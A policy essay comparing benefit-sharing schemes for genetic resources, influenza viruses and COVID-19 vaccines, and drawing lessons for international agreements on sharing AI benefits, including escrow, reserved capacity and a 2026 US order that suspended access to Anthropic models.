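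| Rate | 0.77% of the product's sales, or 0.5% of the crop's sales | 1% of profit or 0.1% of revenue |
| What have companies paid? | Obligatory payments make up 2% of contributions | $7,085 by October 2026 |

People have offered four explanations for the Cali Fund's failure: payment is voluntary, companies get the data whether or not they pay, they fear being charged a second time, and few countries have passed laws to support the fund.

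Payment is voluntary mostly because countries haven't passed laws requiring it. Only national law can turn the convention's "should" into a duty, and Pakhi Das of the organisation Plant-for-the-Planet told AFP that no country had legislation to encourage contributions or was even discussing any. Since no companies are under a compulsory rule, there is no way to compare what companies pay with and without one. Das's account is consistent with the belief that laws would bring in money, but it doesn't show how much they would raise.

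The effect of free access is just as hard to isolate, because every company has it. A tax can raise money from something that is free to use because payment is compulsory. A subscription can raise money even though payment is voluntary, because it excludes people who don't pay. The Cali Fund can neither compel companies to pay nor exclude those that don't, so a company that paid $10 million would receive the same data as a rival that paid nothing.

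The plant treaty offers limited evidence here. Its users must sign a contract before they receive seeds, yet they have paid very little, so controlling access is not enough when the contract makes payment easy to avoid. The standard contract also replaces separate bargains with each supplying country, which gives companies less reason to fear being charged twice for the same seeds, but they still made no voluntary contributions in 2024–2025. Seed companies differ from drug companies, and some may feel that sharing their varieties is contribution enough. Still, the comparison suggests that a reliable certificate would not fill the Cali Fund while payment remained optional.

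Companies' own explanations can't establish whether they fear being charged twice or are free riding, since a company that simply wanted to keep its money could also complain about certificates. A better test would be for several governments to promise to accept the fund's certificates in place of their own charges. If large companies then began to pay, fear of double charging was a serious obstacle, but if they still didn't, free riding would be the more likely explanation. The sum collected so far is strong evidence against relying on goodwill, though Landry is right that it doesn't prove the whole mechanism a failure, because no government has yet backed it with a law.

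### A fund fed by AI companies

The Cali Fund's best feature as a model for AI is that payments don't have to be traced to particular data. A charge calculated from the developer's accounts avoids the tracing that would make a royalty on Malawi's X-rays hard to calculate. Because the fund transfers only money, it also spreads very little dangerous capability.

Large companies that sell many things would object, as the drug industry has. A company that sells advertising, phones and cloud services will say it should pay only on its AI revenue. That may be fair, but when a company puts AI into every product, its accountants will have a lot of freedom to decide which revenue counts. A lower rate charged on total revenue would be cruder but harder to avoid.

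Copying the plant treaty's exemption would be a serious mistake. The equivalent rule for AI would charge developers that keep their models closed and exempt those that release open weights, because others can build on the released models. Rewarding this kind of sharing is harmless with seeds, but with AI it would give a developer a financial reason to release its most capable model just when there might be good reason to keep control of it. A fund could still give a discount for open models, but a developer should owe the full amount until its model has passed an agreed safety test.

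Governments could also copy the seed pool, the part of the treaty that has worked, by letting anyone who signs a standard contract download model weights from a shared library. Limiting the library to small, tested models for farming or translation would keep most of the seed pool's advantages with much less risk. A seed contract can be enforced after a breach because the breeder usually owes money, but a laboratory that leaked dangerous weights could not undo the damage by paying.

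The governments of large markets would have to make payment compulsory. Landry's point about competitors applies especially to developers that are racing one another. Governments could address it by agreeing that the charge begins only when countries with, say, half the world's AI spending have passed the necessary laws. Each government could then legislate without putting the companies it taxes at a lasting disadvantage. The charge could fall on sales in those countries, so that a developer could not avoid it by keeping its headquarters elsewhere.

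There are fewer frontier AI developers than companies that use sequence data, which may make collecting payments easier. Each developer can see whether the others have paid, and a regulator has only a handful of accounts to inspect. But each developer also has more influence over the rules, and a single refusal to pay would cost the fund a larger share of its income.

Governments should agree on the terms of the certificates before they ask for money. If a developer pays into the common fund, the developer and every participating country need to know whether countries may still impose their own charges for AI benefits. A country with a large market may be reluctant to give up that right for an uncertain share of the fund. It could instead keep its charge and credit the developer for payments already made to the fund, so that the developer would at least not pay the full charge twice on the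 same revenue.

The fund would also need money before the companies' payments arrived. Donors have kept the plant treaty's projects going, but governments may not do the same for AI's poorer users indefinitely. Delegates in Yerevan pointed to falling aid and a 27% drop in environmental funding for 2026–2030. Governments could pay for the first few years of grants on a published schedule, with the compulsory charge that would replace their money already written into law.

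## Contracting for vaccines in advance: the influenza framework

The Cali Fund cannot make companies pay, but WHO has had more success with influenza. Under a framework its members adopted in 2011, vaccine makers sign contracts before a pandemic begins, promising WHO a share of any vaccine they later produce. Makers of influenza products also pay WHO cash each year. These payments alone total more than six times the benefits that countries have reported under the Nagoya Protocol.

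### How Indonesia's refusal led to a bargain

Influenza viruses keep changing, so vaccine makers need recent samples. For a long time, laboratories shared them informally through a WHO-coordinated network. In *Pathogen dematerialization and the ABS loophole*, Hampton (2023) describes the samples as a common pool that outside users could draw on freely.

Indonesia broke with this arrangement in 2007. It had samples of H5N1, a bird influenza virus that sometimes infects people and could cause a pandemic if it began spreading easily between them. Foreign companies could use the samples to develop a vaccine, but richer countries dominated vaccine purchases, and Indonesia had no guarantee of getting any. It refused to share more samples without a legally binding agreement on benefits. According to *Attitudes towards transfers of human tissue samples across borders*, it also wanted rules on the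 patents that recipients might take out.

The World Health Assembly, where WHO's members meet, passed its first resolution on the subject that May, but members took four more years to agree on terms. *Negotiating Equitable Access to Influenza Vaccines*, a 2010 article, describes how developing countries wanted the contract that accompanied a virus to oblige its users to share benefits, while developed countries wanted no such obligation. At least one news report said developed countries feared losing the ability to order vaccine in advance.

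The talks failed in 2009 even though a new influenza pandemic, H1N1, had already begun. Countries with H1N1 cases sent samples without demanding anything in return, so manufacturers got the virus without an agreement. Indonesia could withhold H5N1 samples from its own outbreaks, but H1N1 was spreading around the world, so no single country could keep it from manufacturers.

### Two contracts

The 2011 framework uses two Standard Material Transfer Agreements, SMTA1 and SMTA2. WHO's *Standard Material Transfer Agreements (SMTA2) and other contracts* explains SMTA2, which creates the duty to share benefits.

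1. A national laboratory finds an influenza virus with pandemic potential and sends it to WHO's network, now called the Global Influenza Surveillance and Response System. SMTA1 governs transfers between the network's laboratories.
2. The network studies the virus and prepares candidate vaccine viruses, which manufacturers use as starting material.
3. When a laboratory sends virus material to a company or university outside the network, a public tracking system records the transfer. A notice in the shipment tells the recipient that it must sign an SMTA2.
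4. The recipient and WHO agree on the benefits that the recipient will provide.
5. If a pandemic comes, vaccine makers hand over the promised share as they produce it, and WHO distributes the doses.

The framework is a non-binding resolution, but each SMTA2 is a binding contract, so WHO can hold a company to its promise even though governments never agreed on a treaty. The company deals only with WHO, whichever country the virus came from, and so avoids negotiating separately with each country under the Nagoya Protocol.

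### Why manufacturers promised doses and kept their know-how

A maker of vaccines or antiviral drugs must choose at least two of six options. Knowledge Ecology International's *Article 10. WHO Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing System* (2023), a campaign group's comment on the pandemic treaty talks, lists the options each of fourteen vaccine makers had chosen by February 2023.

| Option in the model contract | What the fourteen vaccine makers chose |
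|---|---|
| Donate at least 10% of pandemic vaccine production | All fourteen, at 5% to 10% |
| Reserve at least 10% of production for WHO at affordable prices | All fourteen, at 1% to 7.5% |
| Donate antiviral drugs, or reserve them at affordable prices (two options) | No antiviral maker had signed |
| License technology and know-how to manufacturers in developing countries at affordable royalties | None |
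| Grant royalty-free licences to those manufacturers or to WHO | None |

Nine of the fourteen chose the same terms, donating 8% of their production and reserving 2%. The French company Sanofi promised the most, donating 7.5% and reserving 7.5%. A company that took both vaccine options at the model contract's figures would commit 20%, twice the usual 10%.

Makers of other products need to choose only one option. Becton Dickinson promised to donate 25 million syringes, and Quidel promised to reserve at least 250,000 diagnostic kits. They could have chosen to license their technology, transfer know-how or strengthen laboratories in developing countries, but they too promised products.

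Cost probably explains much of this. A licence can create a lasting competitor, whereas a promise of doses costs a company almost nothing until a pandemic arrives, and then takes only a fixed share of its output. Whatever the companies' reasons, their choices make this the closest biological case of sharing benefits without passing on capability, because under the contracts people in other countries would receive vaccine but not the ability to make it.

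The comparison with AI needs care, because nobody designed the menu to stop a dangerous capability from spreading. Laboratories also send each other dangerous viruses under the framework, and manufacturers want access to those viruses in return for their side of the bargain.

A separate WHO programme of grants and training helped some developing countries make influenza vaccine themselves, giving them some of the know-how that no vaccine maker had offered in exchange for viruses. It added capacity for between 338 million and 600 million pandemic doses from 2007 to 2015, according to *Challenges and successes for the grantees and the Technical Advisory Group*. Marsden and Mazur (2025), in *Balancing Innovation and Equity*, call the results mixed. Fourteen manufacturers took part, each in a different middle-income country, and those whose governments made long-term commitments, such as buying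 seasonal vaccine every year, did better. Africa still has no factory that makes influenza vaccine in bulk.

### More than 100 contracts, but 19 manufacturers

WHO's *15 years of PIP implementation* reports that by December 2025 the framework had raised about $350 million, supported 86 countries, produced more than 100 signed SMTA2s and secured about 11% of future pandemic vaccine production. But WHO's February 2026 statement, *Six years after COVID-19’s global alarm*, counts only 19 contracts with manufacturers.

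The two figures are consistent because most signatories are universities and research institutes, which have to sign when they receive virus material but don't have to provide any benefit. In an earlier count, WHO had 76 contracts of this kind, and 29 of the institutions had volunteered something, usually training. The University of Siena, for example, worked with WHO on a workshop for 13 laboratory staff from 12 countries. Every research contract that Knowledge Ecology International reviewed contained the same sentence promising to "consider contributing".

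The 19 manufacturers appear to be 17 vaccine makers plus the suppliers of syringes and diagnostic kits. WHO signed eight of the 19 contracts in 2025. Most of the eight were probably renewals, since WHO already had 16 manufacturer contracts in early 2023. It reviews each contract at least every four years, and a new contract replaces the old one.

"Secured" also covers different kinds of promises. WHO's total of 250,000 diagnostic kits matches the number in Quidel's contract, which lets WHO buy the kits at an affordable price, so someone would still have to pay for them.

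### What the 11% is a share of

The 11% is a share of the pandemic influenza vaccine that WHO expects the world's manufacturers to produce in the future, not of an existing stockpile. Rawlings, Kim and Huvos (2026) explain the calculation in *Equity and Pandemic Influenza Vaccine Response*. The 17 vaccine makers under contract account for an estimated 87% of future production. For WHO to receive 11% of the world total, they must have promised an average of about 12.6% of their own output. This is more than the usual 10%, probably because some of the largest producers promised more.

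In the best case, WHO would receive about 940 million doses during the first twelve months of production. Marsden and Mazur assume that most H5N1 vaccines would require two doses per person, so this would protect 470 million people. They also cite WHO's moderate estimate of world capacity, 4.13 billion doses a year, which is half the best-case capacity. At that level, WHO's 11% share would be about 450 million doses, enough for some 225 million people.

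If every company divided its share as the most common contract does, WHO would receive four-fifths of these doses free and would have to buy the rest. WHO would also get few doses in the early weeks, when vaccine was scarce everywhere, because a company that had promised 10% of its production would hand over that share only as it made the doses.

A percentage still has an advantage over a fixed number, because WHO's supply grows without renegotiation if manufacturers build larger factories or find a faster production method.

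### The yearly payment

The other half of the bargain is the Partnership Contribution, which influenza product makers pay WHO in cash each year. WHO's *PIP Framework Partnership Contribution* puts the total at $28 million a year. The framework sets this total at half the running costs of the surveillance network, which were about $56.5 million in 2010. Although the network's costs determine the size of the contribution, WHO spends most of the money on preparing countries with weak health systems for a pandemic. It sets some aside for the next pandemic and uses a smaller part to run the framework.

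WHO divides the bill according to each company's "nature and capacities". In practice, Marsden and Mazur report, payments depend on sales of seasonal influenza vaccine. A company with a fifth of those sales would owe $5.6 million a year if WHO divided the bill in strict proportion. Although the framework doesn't cover seasonal viruses, companies sell seasonal vaccine every year. A charge on pandemic vaccine would raise nothing between pandemics, when countries need the money to prepare.

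The charge is also small. World demand for seasonal vaccine was about 760 million doses in 2022, so $28 million comes to less than four cents a dose, and makers of drugs and diagnostic tests are supposed to pay part of the total.

At a review in 2016, industry representatives asked WHO to stop tying the total to the network's costs, which could rise if the network took on other diseases. They also wanted a cap on any increase in the total. Third World Network objected that governments had negotiated the terms in consultation with industry. The rise that the companies feared has not happened so far. WHO's *Influenza* (2024) still gives the total as $28 million, the figure based on the 2010 costs, and inflation has reduced what it can buy.

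### Who pays, and whether they have to

Each year WHO sends a questionnaire to existing contributors, companies and institutions that do influenza research, and everyone who has received virus material, and uses the answers to identify who should pay. WHO's *Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework Partnership Contribution High-level Implementation Plan III* says the contribution is "to be paid" by manufacturers that use the network, which sounds compulsory. Marsden and Mazur write that it is "not obligatory", though most manufacturers pay.

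Both descriptions have some basis. Governments adopted the framework as a resolution, which creates an expectation but does not bind companies as a tax law would. Marsden works for Sanofi, and the article gives an industry view, so Marsden and colleagues have some reason to stress that payment is voluntary. They do not name the manufacturers that fail to pay.

The total collected gives a rough measure of compliance. Payments began in 2012, and $28 million a year for fourteen years would have come to $392 million by the end of 2025. WHO had collected about $350 million, roughly nine-tenths of that. Some of the gap may reflect late payments rather than refusals to pay.

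This record is better than that of the Cali Fund, which also lacks legal force and is nearly empty. Influenza manufacturers deal with WHO every year, and its network supplies the viruses they use to make their products. There are few of them, WHO knows who they are, and each is charged a share of a fixed total. The Cali Fund's potential payers are far more numerous and need nothing from the fund. Any of these differences could explain the result, and two cases are too few to tell which matters most. But they suggest that companies will pay without a legal duty when the charge is modest and the body collecting it provides something they keep needing.

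### What the money has achieved

If WHO had divided the entire $350 million equally among the 86 countries, each would have received about $4 million over fourteen years. That could pay for training and laboratory equipment, but not a vaccine factory.

Rawlings and colleagues credit the money with directly helping 37 countries update their pandemic plans and 11 write or update plans for distributing vaccine. It also helped 16 countries, including Egypt, reach the level at which WHO considers a medicines regulator stable and well-functioning. A regulator matters because a country can't use donated vaccine until someone has approved it.

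They report that 47 of the 48 countries that had received help with regulation licensed at least one vaccine during the COVID-19 pandemic. They give no comparable figure for countries that received no help, so it is hard to tell how much difference the money made. Marsden and Mazur complain that WHO spends some of the money on topics beyond influenza, such as misinformation, and that its reports make real progress hard to judge. The second complaint is fair, since an updated plan may be excellent or may never be used.

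### Signing took years

Contracts took longer to secure than cash. *Review Of WHO Pandemic Flu Preparedness* (Saez, 2016) reports that Anne Huvos of the framework's secretariat told the 2016 review that large manufacturers already familiar with the framework took between 9 and 18 months to conclude an agreement. She said many smaller companies had never supplied a UN agency, so they had to meet WHO's quality requirements, translate labels and arrange export packaging. Most had also promised their output to their own governments, and some had to renegotiate before they could offer WHO anything.

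By March 2016, nearly five years after the framework's adoption, only three large manufacturers had signed contracts. Eight of the fourteen contracts on Knowledge Ecology International's list date from the twelve months after May 2016. If a pandemic had occurred during the first five years, WHO would have had claims on very few companies.

Hampton argues that WHO was also in a weaker bargaining position than the framework's negotiators had expected, and that it has consistently failed to obtain sufficient commitments. Knowledge Ecology International describes a tradeoff for WHO, since companies are more willing to sign when they have to commit less. A 10% share from every manufacturer would yield as many doses as a 20% share from manufacturers with half the world's production, but signing every manufacturer spreads the risk that one factory fails or one government blocks exports. On that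 reasoning, covering 87% of production may justify accepting modest percentages.

### Rourke's critique: access is more secure than benefits

Rourke (2019), in *Access by Design, Benefits if Convenient*, argues that the framework protects the supply of viruses better than the supply of vaccine, because the countries that provide viruses have no contract with the companies that use them. Suppose Indonesia sends a virus to WHO's network under SMTA1, and a French company that has promised doses to WHO under SMTA2 uses it to make vaccine. If the company fails to deliver the doses, Indonesia has no contractual claim against it and must depend on WHO to act.

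Indonesia might receive few doses even if the company kept its promise. WHO gives priority to developing countries, especially affected ones, according to public health risk and need, but it will settle the detailed criteria only after a pandemic starts. The company also gets the virus now, while Indonesia's benefit may come in twenty years or not at all.

WHO's staff defend the framework on practical grounds. *Message from the Head of the PIP Framework Secretariat, Anne Huvos* (2026) calls it the "first and only functioning" global system of its kind for public health. Rawlings and colleagues, who include Huvos, stress that WHO has binding claims on vaccine as factories produce it, so it does not have to wait for donations or compete with rich buyers. They concede that governments could still block the doses, because the contracts are subject to national export rules. The contracts are untested,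 because there has been no influenza pandemic since 2011.

Rourke's legal point still applies, because the newer contracts are also between WHO and the companies. But if the supplying country had its own claim, doses would go to wherever the virus happened to be found, even if people elsewhere were in greater danger, and manufacturers might again have to bargain with each country.

Her argument is stronger against the promised doses than against the cash. Companies pay the Partnership Contribution every year, so poorer countries have already received something in return for the viruses.

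### Viruses as files

Anyone outside the network who receives physical virus material from it must sign an SMTA2. The definition of that material excludes sequence data (Hampton; Geng and Yu), so a company that develops a vaccine from a downloaded sequence, without receiving a sample, has no duty to sign.

The gap is limited for now. Hampton cites an assessment that all the current major influenza vaccine makers have signed, and that their contracts remain enforceable even if they later work only from sequences, so a company that has promised 10% of its vaccine would still owe it. The gap matters more for a new company that starts with sequence data and never orders a virus, and for a signatory renegotiating its contract, which could ask for easier terms because it no longer needs what WHO provides.

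In 2019 the World Health Assembly partly closed a related gap. According to WHO, some indirect uses of virus material now also require a contract. The change did not add sequence data to the definition.

Governments and companies had already discussed the problem at the 2016 review. An industry representative said companies would consider extending the definition to sequences that they use directly to develop and make commercial pandemic products. Industry groups strongly opposed any system for tracing the general use of sequences, which they said could slow research. Third World Network wanted databases to identify everyone who downloaded a sequence and require them to accept the framework's obligations. GISAID, which hosts a large influenza database, suggested tagging sequences to alert commercial users to what they might owe.

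The tag would burden scientists least, but it would be easy to ignore. Identifying every user would give WHO a list to pursue, but only if the same sequence was not available from another database. *Pre-IGWG7 informals outcomes* (2026), a summary of the later talks on a wider pandemic system, records similar doubts about whether access is enough to make companies sign.

Knowledge Ecology International proposes a levy of, for example, 2% on sales of pandemic products that earn more than $100 million a year. The money would reward people who openly share viruses, data, inventions or know-how that proved useful. Companies would owe the levy on their sales regardless of how they had accessed the virus, so they could not avoid it by using genetic sequence data instead of a physical sample.

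### An advance contract with AI developers

AI developers could make similar promises about their services. A developer might agree that, during a major cyberattack, it would give 10% of the computing capacity behind its code-scanning service to countries that had not bought access. Hospitals and power companies there would get software fixes, while the model stayed in the developer's data centre. As with vaccines, the developer would give up little until an emergency, and the help would grow with its capacity.

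If developers could choose from a menu of benefits to share, many would probably offer services and discounts and keep their most valuable models, as the vaccine makers kept their technology. That would limit the spread of capabilities, but it might also leave out safe benefits that recipients need, such as engineering courses or small models in local languages. Drafters could make one of these compulsory or pay for it through a separate public programme, as WHO did with vaccine-making. They would also have to cap the capabilities that developers could share, so that a dangerous release of open weights would not count as a benefit.

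AI developers may have less reason to sign than vaccine makers, who need viruses from WHO's network. Developers don't depend on any international body in the same way. The nearest substitute might be a shared network of public laboratories that test models for dangerous capabilities. If many governments accepted the results, a developer would save time by passing one set of tests. If the network cost $100 million a year, developers could together pay half that amount, in proportion to their AI sales, to train regulators and security teams in poorer countries. A developer with 30% of the sales would pay $15 million.

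This would work only if important markets required the tests or customers refused to buy without them. The duty should also apply to every company above a certain size that sells AI services, whether or not it uses the network. Otherwise, a developer could escape the duty by selling outside the network, just as a vaccine maker can by working from a downloaded sequence.

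## Whether promised goods arrive in an emergency

Under a WHO framework, vaccine makers have promised the organization a share of their output in the next influenza pandemic, but no pandemic has yet tested those contracts. A country that accepts doses instead of the means to make them depends on its supplier to deliver when everyone wants doses. The nearest tests are the 2009 H1N1 influenza pandemic, which began before the framework existed, and COVID-19, which the framework does not cover. Access to AI was tested in June 2026, when an American government order took two leading models offline without notice.

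### Donated vaccine in the 2009 pandemic

When H1N1 appeared in April 2009, GlaxoSmithKline and Sanofi Pasteur had already pledged 110 million doses of H5N1 vaccine for developing countries, but no legal agreement backed the pledge. In May the companies switched the pledge to H1N1 vaccine and raised it to 150 million doses, and other donors later brought the total to about 200 million. A committee that reviewed WHO's response found that 78 million doses, or 39% of the total pledged, reached 77 countries.

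| Stage | Donated doses |
|---|---|
| Pledged | 200 million |
| Committed in signed contracts | 122.5 million |
| Delivered by early March 2010 | 2.2 million |
| Delivered by the end of May 2010 | 38.8 million |
| Delivered by 1 August 2010 | 60.5 million |
| Delivered in all | 78 million |

*US Public Support for Vaccine Donation to Poorer Countries* points out that fair access depends on when doses arrive as well as how many there are. In the 2009 H1N1 pandemic, China, Hungary and Australia began vaccinating people in late September with vaccine from their own manufacturers, and the United States had its first doses in October. According to the National Academies, even in the United States and Hong Kong, vaccine arrived at the peak of the main wave, largely too late to protect people. Donated vaccine came months later, and had reached only seven countries by early March 2010, according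 to the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *WHO* (2010). Bangladesh, the largest recipient in WHO's *H1N1 Pandemic Vaccine Deployment Update* (2010), was still receiving doses on 30 July, and WHO declared the pandemic over on 10 August.

Rich governments had bought almost all the early vaccine supply through advance orders. When WHO asked manufacturers to reserve 10% of production for UN agencies to buy, many had little to offer because of those orders. Governments also put their own people first. *Negotiating Equitable Access to Influenza Vaccines* reports that Australia told its manufacturer CSL to meet Australian needs before exporting vaccine to the United States. The United States pledged a tenth of its purchases to WHO in September, but in October it postponed the donation until all at-risk Americans had access. Canada had chosen a Canadian manufacturer because it feared that other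 countries would restrict exports.

Donor governments agreed to give vaccine only after they learned that one dose was enough for an adult and that the virus was mild. They would probably have donated less if the virus had been deadlier.

Contracting and planning added to the delays caused by hoarding. WHO had to write the donation contracts during the emergency, and it signed the first, with GlaxoSmithKline, on 9 November 2009. The United Kingdom did not sign until the following May. By the end of that month only 19 of 44 eligible African countries had received vaccine, mostly because the others had not finished their plans for distributing it.

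WHO delivered antiviral drugs much faster. Roche had donated a stockpile in 2006, and WHO had rehearsed how to ship it. On 2 May 2009 WHO decided to send treatments to Mexico and 71 lower-income countries. The first shipments arrived five days later and the last on 25 May.

The influenza framework's advance contracts should save months of negotiation, but manufacturers must still make the vaccine. Rockman, Laurie and Barr (2020) estimated in *Pandemic Influenza Vaccines* that preparing and testing a suitable virus takes three to six months, so vaccine would arrive after the first wave had passed through many countries.

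### COVAX and India's export ban

In April 2020, WHO, the vaccine alliance Gavi and other partners launched COVAX, a scheme to buy and distribute COVID-19 vaccines. It aimed to supply up to 2 billion doses by the end of 2021, including 950 million for lower-income countries. Gavi (2023) reports that these countries had received 830 million by the deadline, about 87% of their target, and that COVAX delivered the rest within weeks.

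This is far better than the 2009 record, but many of the doses came late. COVAX delivered about 900 million doses to all countries in 2021, and Inter Press Service reports that 310 million of them were delivered in December.

Deliveries had started quickly. The first doses reached a lower-income country in January 2021, 39 days after vaccination began in rich ones. In April, however, India faced a severe wave of infections and in effect banned vaccine exports. The Serum Institute of India, a key supplier, had been expected to provide as many as a billion doses, according to Press Herald (2022). COVAX was slow to admit how many doses it would lose. According to Devex, it forecast 2 billion doses in January and still expected 1.9 billion at the end of June, before cutting the figure to 1.425 billion in September. COVAX delivered less than half of its June forecast.

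COVAX had also struggled to raise money in 2020, and national governments placed their orders first. Some of COVAX's own deals were firmer than others. *International Collaboration to Ensure Equitable Access to Vaccines for COVID‐19* lists four that together covered 1.07 billion doses, not counting options for more, and 700 million of those doses were covered by a memorandum of understanding or a "statement of intent".

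Firmer contracts would have helped with manufacturers but not with India's government, whose export ban stopped doses that the Serum Institute had agreed to supply to COVAX. The Pandemic Agreement's target of sharing 20% of production as factories make it is twice the usual promise under the influenza framework, but it would also be vulnerable to export bans.

India was using its vaccine at home. Gavi estimates that the country's vaccination campaign helped prevent 3.6 million deaths in 2021, and the Serum Institute's product accounted for over 80% of the vaccinations. Few governments would export doses in those circumstances, so an agreement that relies on a government doing so is fragile.

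Late doses were still valuable. In modelling commissioned by COVAX, Imperial College London estimated that the scheme had prevented about 857,000 deaths in lower-income countries by late 2021 and 2.7 million by the end of 2022.

### Whether local factories have been more reliable

Many governments concluded from COVID-19 that they needed vaccine factories closer to home, and mpox strengthened their case. The Independent Panel's *Regional self-reliance for innovation and manufacturing of pandemic tools* (2025) compares the mpox outbreaks of 2022 and 2024. Health services in Europe and North America quickly drew on vaccine stockpiles when the disease spread there in 2022. When it surged in Africa in 2024, vaccine arrived months later and in small quantities, partly because wealthy countries were hoarding the preferred vaccines. By 22 April 2025, Africa had received about 1.05 million doses,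 and health workers had administered 662,740 of them.

The most ambitious response is the mRNA Technology Transfer Programme. WHO set it up in 2021 with the Medicines Patent Pool, which negotiates licences for poorer countries. Vaccines based on messenger RNA (mRNA) give human cells instructions for making a piece of a virus, so a factory can switch to a new disease largely by changing the instructions. Afrigen, a South African company, developed a production process and has passed it to partners elsewhere. By October 2025 the network had 16 manufacturers on four continents, according to the Medicines Patent Pool (2025).

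So far the programme has produced skills and equipment more than vaccine. Sinergium in Argentina has a facility and trained staff but wants investment in early research. An Indian partner was still looking forward to establishing commercial-grade production. The 2026–2030 phase aims for lasting capacity in at least ten countries and up to 1.9 billion doses in a pandemic. The Independent Panel warns that manufacturers also need freedom from other companies' patents, because they can't stay in business without new products to sell.

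Local manufacturing capacity has been fairly reliable for the countries that have it. The first three countries to vaccinate in 2009 all had their own manufacturers, and India could turn to its own manufacturers in 2021. Such countries also tend to have more money and stronger scientific institutions, so local manufacturing may not fully explain their access to vaccines.

Regional manufacturing has protected host countries much better than their neighbours. AstraZeneca transferred its technology to the Serum Institute in India partly so that the factory there could supply poorer countries. A vaccine plant in Senegal would likewise protect Senegal first, and Mali would depend on Senegal's government instead of a European one.

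Reliable supply also depends on how much of the production process a country receives. During COVID-19, Brazil's public manufacturer Bio-Manguinhos learned from AstraZeneca how to make the vaccine's active ingredient and fill the vials. Mexico received only the filling stage, so its factory had to wait for ingredients from abroad.

The cost is harder to establish. The Medicines Patent Pool asks for "modest additional investment" without naming a sum. The larger expense is probably keeping a factory ready between pandemics. If that cost $20 million a year, a country would spend $300 million over fifteen years without a pandemic. Sales of routine vaccines can cover part of this cost, which helps explain why influenza manufacturers with steady government orders did better than others.

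### When Anthropic switched off its models

On 12 June 2026, the American government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and the company's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it was disabling both models for all customers to be sure of complying. Allies received no exemption, and The News International's *Why did Trump just cut allied nations off from Anthropic AI?* (2026) lists Canada, France, Germany, the United Kingdom, Japan and Italy among the countries affected.

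The government cited national security. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, but argued that it revealed only minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. Anthropic had a commercial interest in playing down the danger, and the order gave no details that could confirm or contradict the company's account.

The Commerce Department withdrew the restrictions on 30 June, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. ICT Business' *US Lifts Export Controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 AI Models* reported that Mythos 5 remained limited to approved organisations after the restrictions ended.

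The interruption probably did limited harm, because Fable 5 had launched only that month and Anthropic's older models kept working. A hospital that had relied on the model for two years would have had far more trouble. Such concerns also affected OpenAI, which had been asked to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

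The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), advised AI companies and their customers to evaluate whether they need controls that check users' nationality. A provider with such controls could obey a similar order by cutting off only foreigners, so Americans may not lose access along with everyone else next time.

### How a model differs from a vaccine dose

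Only one person can use a given dose of vaccine, but people in many countries can use the same AI model at once. India kept more vaccine for its own people by stopping exports. The order to Anthropic gave Americans no extra access, and for a time they lost the models too. While a provider has spare capacity, its government has little reason to exclude foreigners for the sake of users at home. It might still exclude them over security concerns, and a major cyberattack would heighten those concerns just when other countries most needed help.

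But computing power is limited. Suppose a cyberattack hits fifty countries, and customers ask a developer to scan 400,000 computer systems a day when its service can scan only 100,000. Serving a foreign hospital would then delay a domestic user, and the developer's government might insist, as Australia did with CSL, that domestic users go first. A promise to reserve 10% of capacity for poorer countries would face the same pressure as a promise to supply vaccines.

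Once a developer decides to keep such a promise, it can deliver much faster than a vaccine maker, because it has no doses to manufacture, ship or keep cold. It can move chips from less urgent work to the scanning service almost at once, and can use them for other work again when the emergency ends.

Access to a hosted model can be withdrawn as quickly as it is granted. A country keeps the doses it has already received even if the supplier's government later bans exports, but every clinic can lose a hosted model on the same afternoon. A government can cut off harmless users through the same controls that let a provider block dangerous ones.

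### Remedies and what they would spread

An agreement could reduce these risks in several ways, and some would spread more capability than others.

| Remedy | What an AI agreement would require | Main weakness | Dangerous capability it spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockpile | Recipients keep finished results and small, tested models on their own computers | The stock may not suit the emergency | Very little, unless it includes a powerful model |
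| Reserved capacity in a third country | Chips set aside there run approved models for recipients | The supplier's government can still forbid the service | Some, because another country now houses the model |
| Escrow | A neutral body holds a copy of the model and passes it to a licensed operator if the supplier withdraws without good reason | The supplier's government may forbid the deposit | The most of the five |
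| Notice period | The supplier keeps the service running for a fixed time after announcing its withdrawal | A security order can override it | None beyond existing access |
| Penalty paid from a deposit | The supplier loses money lodged in advance if it fails to deliver | Money may not buy a substitute | Very little |

Stockpiles have the best record in health emergencies. The antivirals of 2009 are one example. Another is the Ebola vaccine trial in Uganda, which researchers could begin within four days of the outbreak in January 2025 because vaccine was already in place and trial plans had been approved in advance. But a stockpile can contain the wrong thing. Governments had stored vaccine against H5N1 before 2009, and Rockman and colleagues note that it was no use against H1N1. An AI stockpile for a hospital could include software fixes, treatment guidelines and a small diagnostic model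 that works offline. Prepaid credits for a hosted model would not be a stockpile, because the provider could still refuse to honour them.

Reserving chips in a third country would protect recipients from a shortage of computing power elsewhere. It would not have kept Fable 5 running in June, because the order applied to foreign nationals wherever they were. Recipients would have had to use the chips to run a model from another country, or one with open weights. The host government could also take the chips for its own people in an emergency, much as India kept the Serum Institute's vaccine, so dividing them among several hosts would be safer.

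Escrow would protect recipients best, but it would also be the most dangerous option. It creates a second copy of the model that thieves might steal, and a dispute over safety could trigger its release. If the contract had treated June's order as an unjustified withdrawal, the escrow body would have had to pass on a model that the American government considered unsafe. An exception for safety would prevent this, but a government could then call any withdrawal a safety measure. The parties would therefore need an independent panel to decide whether the exception applies, and the operator should be allowed to host the model but not to distribute copies.

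Even then, escrow suits only the narrow range of models that are too dangerous for anyone to download but not so dangerous that a single theft would be a disaster. The developer can release safer models from the start, and there should be no extra copy of more dangerous ones. Within that range, an older model that testers know well would be a better choice than the newest one.

A notice period carries no such risk, but a company can't promise one on its government's behalf, so governments would have to sign the agreement too. They could keep the right to suspend a model immediately in a security emergency, but the suspension would lapse after, say, fourteen days unless they explained their reasons to the panel. Meanwhile, the supplier would have to keep an older model available, as Anthropic did.

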